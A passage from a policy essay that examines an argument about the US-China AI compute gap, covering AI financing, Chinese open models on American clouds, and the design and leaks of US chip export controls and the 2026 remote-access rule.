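Spending follows the pattern Heim described. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecast that 13 Chinese companies would spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail U.S. Peers* (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's expected the gap in computing infrastructure to widen over the next two years, partly because Chinese companies have smaller revenues.

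But AI revenue pays for only a small part of the chips in either country. The seven Chinese developers earn the equivalent of less than 8 per cent of the Chinese spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn a little over $100 billion a year, about an eighth of the American spending. Older businesses such as advertising and e-commerce cover some of the difference, and much of the rest comes from investors and lenders. Five big American technology companies raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies depend more on bank loans and share sales. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, twenty times as much as in 2025.

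At present, then, the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn, and a country's existing stock of chips is only one influence on those expectations. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used to say that his company's problem "has never been funding" and blamed the embargo on chips, but *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks that finance will probably constrain China more than chips in the long run. If he is right, America's compute advantage is partly a result of its deeper capital markets, and China would stay behind for some time even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

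Heim conceded that Chinese state subsidies could replace some of the missing revenue. Rhodium estimates that state funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, and 47 per cent of investment in chips and servers. It expects any larger state effort to also concentrate on chips. That money may eventually ease the shortage, but it does little to help developers pay for servers now.

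The part of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research could matter most, but the returns to extra virtual employees there may fall quickly. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, models a thousandfold increase in research talent. Even if every AI researcher is as good as the best humans, progress speeds up only 25 times, because the researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. If returns diminish at a constant rate, ten times as many researchers would speed up progress about threefold. However, the model holds compute fixed, and a country with ten times the chips could also run more experiments. The model therefore supports Heim's emphasis on compute but casts doubt on measuring the advantage by the number of virtual employees.

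### Chinese models on American chips

Heim also argued that a shortage of compute limits China's influence abroad, because a country that can barely meet its own demand cannot serve foreign customers. Developers of open-weight models, however, can reach foreign users without servers of their own.

American companies already provide much of this service. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counted at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, that offered DeepSeek's latest model. They argue that American data centres are helping Chinese models spread, which adds to China's soft power and earns its developers some revenue. Luong describes a feedback loop that competes with Heim's, in which wide adoption of open models leads outsiders to improve and adapt them, attracting more users. By March 2026,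 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The best reply is that these models still need chips, and whoever has the most chips can make the most use of them. An American company can run a thousand copies of a Chinese model as easily as of an American one of the same size, and use them to serve its own customers. Publishing good models therefore makes America's chips more valuable. It also sends much of the income from serving users to the cloud provider, and the developer loses data it would have collected on its own servers. Heim's claim about the number of virtual employees still holds, but his claim about soft power is weaker, because the world can come to rely on Chinese models without relying on Chinese compute.

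### Pooling scarce chips

American compute is divided among competing companies, so another government could try to beat them by putting most of its country's chips into one project. The AI Futures Project, which took this possibility seriously, estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 per cent. It imagined China pooling two thirds of its chips, which would give the project 10 per cent of the world's total. The group expected the leading American company to have 15 to 20 per cent by then, or one and a half to two times as much as the Chinese project. That is a much smaller gap than the fivefold one between the two countries.

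Such pooling would narrow the gap in the best model but leave China with 5 per cent of the world's chips for every other company and use, against 55 to 60 per cent in the United States, a ratio of at least eleven to one. It would therefore address Heim's first worry, model quality, while strengthening his third premise. The trade-off would be worthwhile for China if one very capable model could decide the competition. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts pooling in 2026, but Rhodium's account from September of that year describes separate companies raising their own money.

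### Adoption, electricity and industry

The fourth premise, that deployment at scale decides economic and strategic advantage, assumes that an economy can use all the virtual employees its chips can run. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves, and think this will limit how fast AI affects the economy. One of their examples is that AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. In the table's terms, if each economy could absorb only 10 virtual employees until it reorganised, America's 60 and China's 16 would produce the same amount.

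The queues for coding tools suggest that at least one large market can absorb far more compute than it gets. But coding may be unusually easy to hand over to AI, because a programmer can test the result at once. Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as removable by institutions, for example by making drug testing more efficient. The country that reforms faster could then gain more even with fewer chips, and Heim's argument doesn't show which country that will be.

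Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) reports that spending on AI infrastructure accounted for nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter of 2026. This doesn't yet show that more compute brings a lasting economic advantage, because building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI agents running in them turn out to be useful. The commentary also argues that most of AI's value goes to the wider economy rather than to the companies that build it. If so, countries that adopt AI well can benefit without owning much of it.

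Electricity could limit the United States sooner than China. Anthropic projected in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, about the output of 50 large reactors, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judged that China leads in energy while the United States and its allies dominate chips and cloud services. Delays in connecting data centres to power would leave chips idle and shrink the usable American lead. The AI Futures Project expected the United States to find enough power through 2028 but thought a longer race would favour China. Data centres are also putting growing pressure on China's grid, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*, but chips still limit China more than power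 does.

China's government may also want something different from AI. Miller's impression in 2024 was that it cared less about consumer services than about robotics and factories, where it hoped to get good returns from scarce compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to human-level AI mattered, but China is pursuing another approach. A camera that spots faulty parts on a production line needs much less compute than an agent that writes software all day. For work like that, *w* is so small that a tenfold gap in compute may not matter, and access to factories and devices matters more. Goujon and colleagues rate China dominant in connected devices.

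Miller doubted this strategy could work alone, because developers learn much of what they know from consumer and business users. His objection is strongest for general-purpose robots, which may need large models and a lot of training. It is weaker for narrow industrial systems, and Heim himself thought China might already lead in computer vision.

### Security uses that need few chips

The amount of compute needed for military and intelligence uses varies even more. Heim and Huang accepted that limits on compute would hamper mass surveillance, which has to process data on millions of people, but would have less effect on applications with a single user. A small team using one capable model to plan a cyberattack or design a weapon might need only a few servers. China has enough chips for that by any estimate, and the same capability will need fewer chips as efficiency improves.

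For these uses, the model gap matters more than the compute gap, which is the reverse of Heim's general argument. Extra compute could still help defenders, because they need many virtual employees to search all the software a country depends on, while an attacker may need to find only one flaw.

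## What the argument implies for export controls and compute governance

Heim's fifth premise is that American policy should protect and use the compute gap. He expects export controls to raise China's costs and limit how many companies, experiments and users its chips can support, but not to stop one well-supplied company from training one good model. On this view, a competitive Chinese model doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

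That is reasonable, but it discards the most visible test of the controls, so their supporters need to name another. In the RAND version of the essay, Heim wants the government to develop "a clearer understanding of their actual impact" but doesn't say what it should measure. The other premises suggest some possible tests.

| Measure | What would count as failure | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
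| American lead in compute, including chips that China rents or smuggles | The lead shrinks for several years | About five to one at the end of 2025, with no comparable earlier figure |
| Rent for the same chip in each country | No higher in China, and no rationing there | Reportedly lower in China in 2024, but widespread rationing in 2026 |
| Number of companies near the frontier | China has as many as the United States | Three in the United States, and more in China than Heim expected |
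| Revenue from AI services | Chinese revenue catches up | Seven Chinese developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do |
| Model gap | It closes even as training runs grow | About four to nine months, with no clear trend |

The controls score badly when measured by the number of companies and fairly well when measured by revenue. But Chinese developers also lack funding, and bad management leaves some of their chips idle, so none of these measures isolates the effect of the controls. A better test is to compare the same measures shortly before and after a rule changes.

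### How the controls leaked

Heim blames poor execution for much of what went wrong and calls the government's responses "too little, too late". His examples include the chips that TSMC made for Huawei and the physical bridges that restricted Chinese chipmakers built to unrestricted buildings, where they could use advanced equipment. Three other failures offer more lessons for designing controls.

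The original rules of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits at once, one on computing power and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia kept the computing power of its A100 and H100, slowed the connections, and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). By then Chinese companies had stocked up, and DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s.

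Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had slow processors and fast memory because the revised rules limited computing power but not memory bandwidth. This design suits deployment, where memory speed often limits performance. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch the language model's parameters and stored data about the conversation from memory. Venkat Somala, a former congressional staff member, estimated that chips use about 10 per cent of their peak computing power while generating text, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training.

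Suppose a chip has to read 40 gigabytes of parameters for every token. An H100 reads 3.4 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most 85 tokens a second in a single conversation. An H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and can produce up to 100, despite its much slower processor. The H20 is 18 per cent faster in this example. Somala's *Ban the H20* gives a figure of 20 per cent for chips handling few conversations at once.

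When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's next token, so the H100's extra computing power becomes useful again. But each conversation has its own stored data, which grows as the conversation gets longer, so memory still limits long agent tasks. DeepSeek found a way to shrink this data by more than 90 per cent through software, which makes computing power matter more for short and medium-length tasks.

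If deployment decides the competition, as Heim argues, a rule that limits only computing power misses much of what it should control. Heim complained that officials took months to act on the H20 despite warnings. Delay is especially harmful with chips like the H20 because they stay useful for longer. Somala thought a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 per cent of the current generation's performance in deployment.

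A failure of secrecy weakened the control on high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, but according to Heim, industry had leaked the plan in July. Chinese companies used those five months to stockpile enough for what Heim expected to be the next few years. The stock seems to have run down sooner, since memory had become Huawei's main bottleneck by 2026. That fits Somala's estimate that a control takes one to two years to have its full effect. Judging a control sooner will tend to make it look weaker than it is. DeepSeek released R1 about 15 months after the United States restricted the H800, so the judgments of export controls that followed may have come too early.

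### From selling chips to renting them

The United States lifted its ban on H20 exports to China in July 2025 and loosened its controls further in January 2026. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

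Under the rule, shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States, and could not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen the people using its chips remotely, and the exporter had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

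The volume cap is the most relevant condition by Heim's standard, but it applies to each product rather than to total compute. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have sent 500,000 to China. The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100, so that would add about 18 per cent to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It would increase China's deployment capacity by more than that, because the H200 has faster memory. The required testing confirms that a chip is what the exporter says it is, but American officials would have to rely largely on checks by the Chinese buyer to learn how it is later used.

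Beijing restricted purchases of American chips to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, so American permission to sell did not guarantee a sale.

The US government confirmed in May 2026 that a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the same subsidiary could legally rent those chips from somebody else. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. The bureau repeated the advice in 2014.

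The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the remote-access gap on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this country-based requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

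Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. If each chip worked as fast as those that trained DeepSeek-V3, that many would need five months to repeat V3's final training run and about eight years to complete one the size of GPT-5's.

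The threshold is harder to apply to deployment, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips at each of many sites. The rule counts data centres as one if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads, but unconnected sites under different owners could escape it. Even so, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly a million chips abroad, and keeping them all would take about 1,350 such sites.

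Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. This deadline is a good opportunity for the before-and-after test. Rented chips make up over a third of ChinaTalk's total for China, so losing most of them should lead to tighter rationing or higher prices in the following months. If neither happens, the bureau has granted many licences, companies have evaded the rule, or Chinese companies needed the rented chips less than ChinaTalk's estimate suggests.

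### Where the chips are, who uses them and what for

Heim reduces compute governance to three questions: where the chips are, who uses them, and for what. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed the same questions worldwide. The legal publisher JD Supra described the Bureau of Industry and Security as "closely monitoring locations, end users, and end uses" under the rule. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in the remote-access rule, which applies similar questions to a smaller group of companies.

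A chip's location is easiest to establish when it is first delivered, and harder once somebody resells it. To find out who is using a chip, the government depends on cloud companies. They sign the contracts and collect the payments, and they can cut off a customer at any time, which a company that has sold a chip cannot do. The remote-access rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. TSMC's dealings with Huawei's proxy show how a customer can get around such checks. A cloud company also loses revenue when it turns a customer away, so it has a reason not to check customers too thoroughly.

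Finding out what customers do with the chips is harder still. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media user, because the bureau considers them less dangerous. But the same chips can also run language models. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but to tell the two uses apart, it may need data that customers want to keep private.

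Heim counts the ability to serve foreign markets as part of the American advantage, which favours building American infrastructure abroad. A government that rents compute from an American company has less need for Huawei, and the company can check who else uses the chips. The remote-access rule's exemption for American companies also favours this approach. But hardware alone may not be enough, since American clouds also run Chinese open-weight models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) therefore recommends more support for American open models, as well as adjustments to the controls.

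Heim and Azhar also discussed the concern that compute is too concentrated. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Regulators therefore have only a few companies to supervise, but those companies and their government also gain power over everyone who rents from them. The Commerce Department has said that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule. Countries worried about such pressure have a reason to keep a second supplier, possibly a Chinese one, and that reason grows stronger as the United States uses its advantage more forcefully.

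### Would selling more chips work better?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that tighter controls speed up China's progress towards making its own chips, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. His first claim has some support. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covered a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. A ban on Nvidia's chips also gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese analysts pointed to a different cause, saying demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips. They also said tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced compute.

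The second half, that sales would hold back China's chip industry, is weaker, because Beijing restricted purchases even when Washington allowed them. A government so determined to become self-reliant will probably pursue that goal whatever the United States sells. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that some policymakers felt misled by the claim, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

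Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, allows a rough test of the self-reliance argument. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies under two policies. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies, and the gap peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and then narrows. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the gap doubles from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production.

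| American lead in 2030 | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth in Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement removes about the same amount of Chinese companies' compute whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly, even though the difference between 17 and 5 in the ratios of American to Chinese compute looks much larger than the difference between 5 and 3. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in every case. With slow growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement reduces Chinese companies' compute from 20 units to 6. With fast growth, it reduces it from 33 to 20. Fast growth has an effect of similar size, adding 13 or 14 units under either policy.

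The dispute then depends on whether strict enforcement would cause Chinese production to grow fast. If it did, and a transactional policy kept production growing slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be five to one under both policies. Strict enforcement would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027. But it would also leave Chinese companies owning more of their chips by 2030, while under the transactional policy they would rent many of them from American companies, and Washington could cut off their access in a crisis. This is the best argument for keeping China dependent on American chips, and it supports renting chips to China more than selling them.

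Enforcement is unlikely to have such a large effect on production. Chinese companies already want more chips than Huawei can make, and Huawei is limited by a shortage of memory and advanced equipment, which extra orders would do little to relieve. That favours strict enforcement, at least for the next few years, as long as the controls on memory and equipment hold. Rhodium does not expect either scenario to happen in full, because fear of Chinese retaliation and disputes within the White House will probably stop the United States from committing to either.

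### Containment and retaliation

Heim's reasoning also makes it harder to answer the objection that the controls are meant to hold back China's economy. The US government justifies the remote-access rule by the risk that China will use advanced AI to develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. Many such uses need few chips, so a limit on total compute does little to prevent them. It does much more to limit how widely ordinary Chinese companies can use AI, and a Chinese official who read Heim's essay could fairly conclude that the objection is right.

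Supporters can reply that the same chips serve civilian and military users, and that some security uses, such as mass surveillance, need a lot of compute. The exemption for recommender systems also shows some attempt to spare ordinary business. But if the main benefit of the controls is a larger American lead in deployment across the economy, they work partly by slowing China's growth, and the United States should expect Beijing to respond accordingly. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the bureau filed the remote-access rule, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported. China had already shown during the 2025 trade dispute that it could restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets.

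Luong argues that export controls are also poorly suited to limiting the data that Chinese factories generate when they use AI, which companies can use to improve industrial models. Open models reduce the compute that factories need, so these improvements depend less and less on advanced chips. The United States could therefore suffer the consequences of seeming to contain China's economy without holding back the industry in which China is strongest.

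### What the extra time is for

Heim thinks export controls can only buy time, and that governments also have to make society more resilient to dangerous uses of AI. This follows from Heim's work with Pilz and Brown on falling costs, which implies that countries with few chips, and eventually small groups, will reach any given capability. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) likewise concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner wants the United States to combine narrower controls with sustained investment in innovation.

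Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for limits on the speed of frontier development, because AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help. As Rhodium describes the argument, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, so export controls should be as strict as possible. A compute lead would then give American companies time to make their models safer, whereas Heim mainly wants the United States to use its chips to deploy more AI. The two aims conflict to some extent, since the extra income from deployment pays for faster development.

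Under either plan, defenders have limited time to build resilience. At the current model gap, they have perhaps four to nine months between the release of a new American capability and the arrival of a Chinese model that matches it, often with open weights that no cloud company can withdraw. The gap may be longer for hacking, since Kimi K3 performed poorly in the British and American tests. Defenders could use those months to find and fix flaws in important software, but only if they get access to the best American models, and enough chips to run them, before Chinese models catch up.
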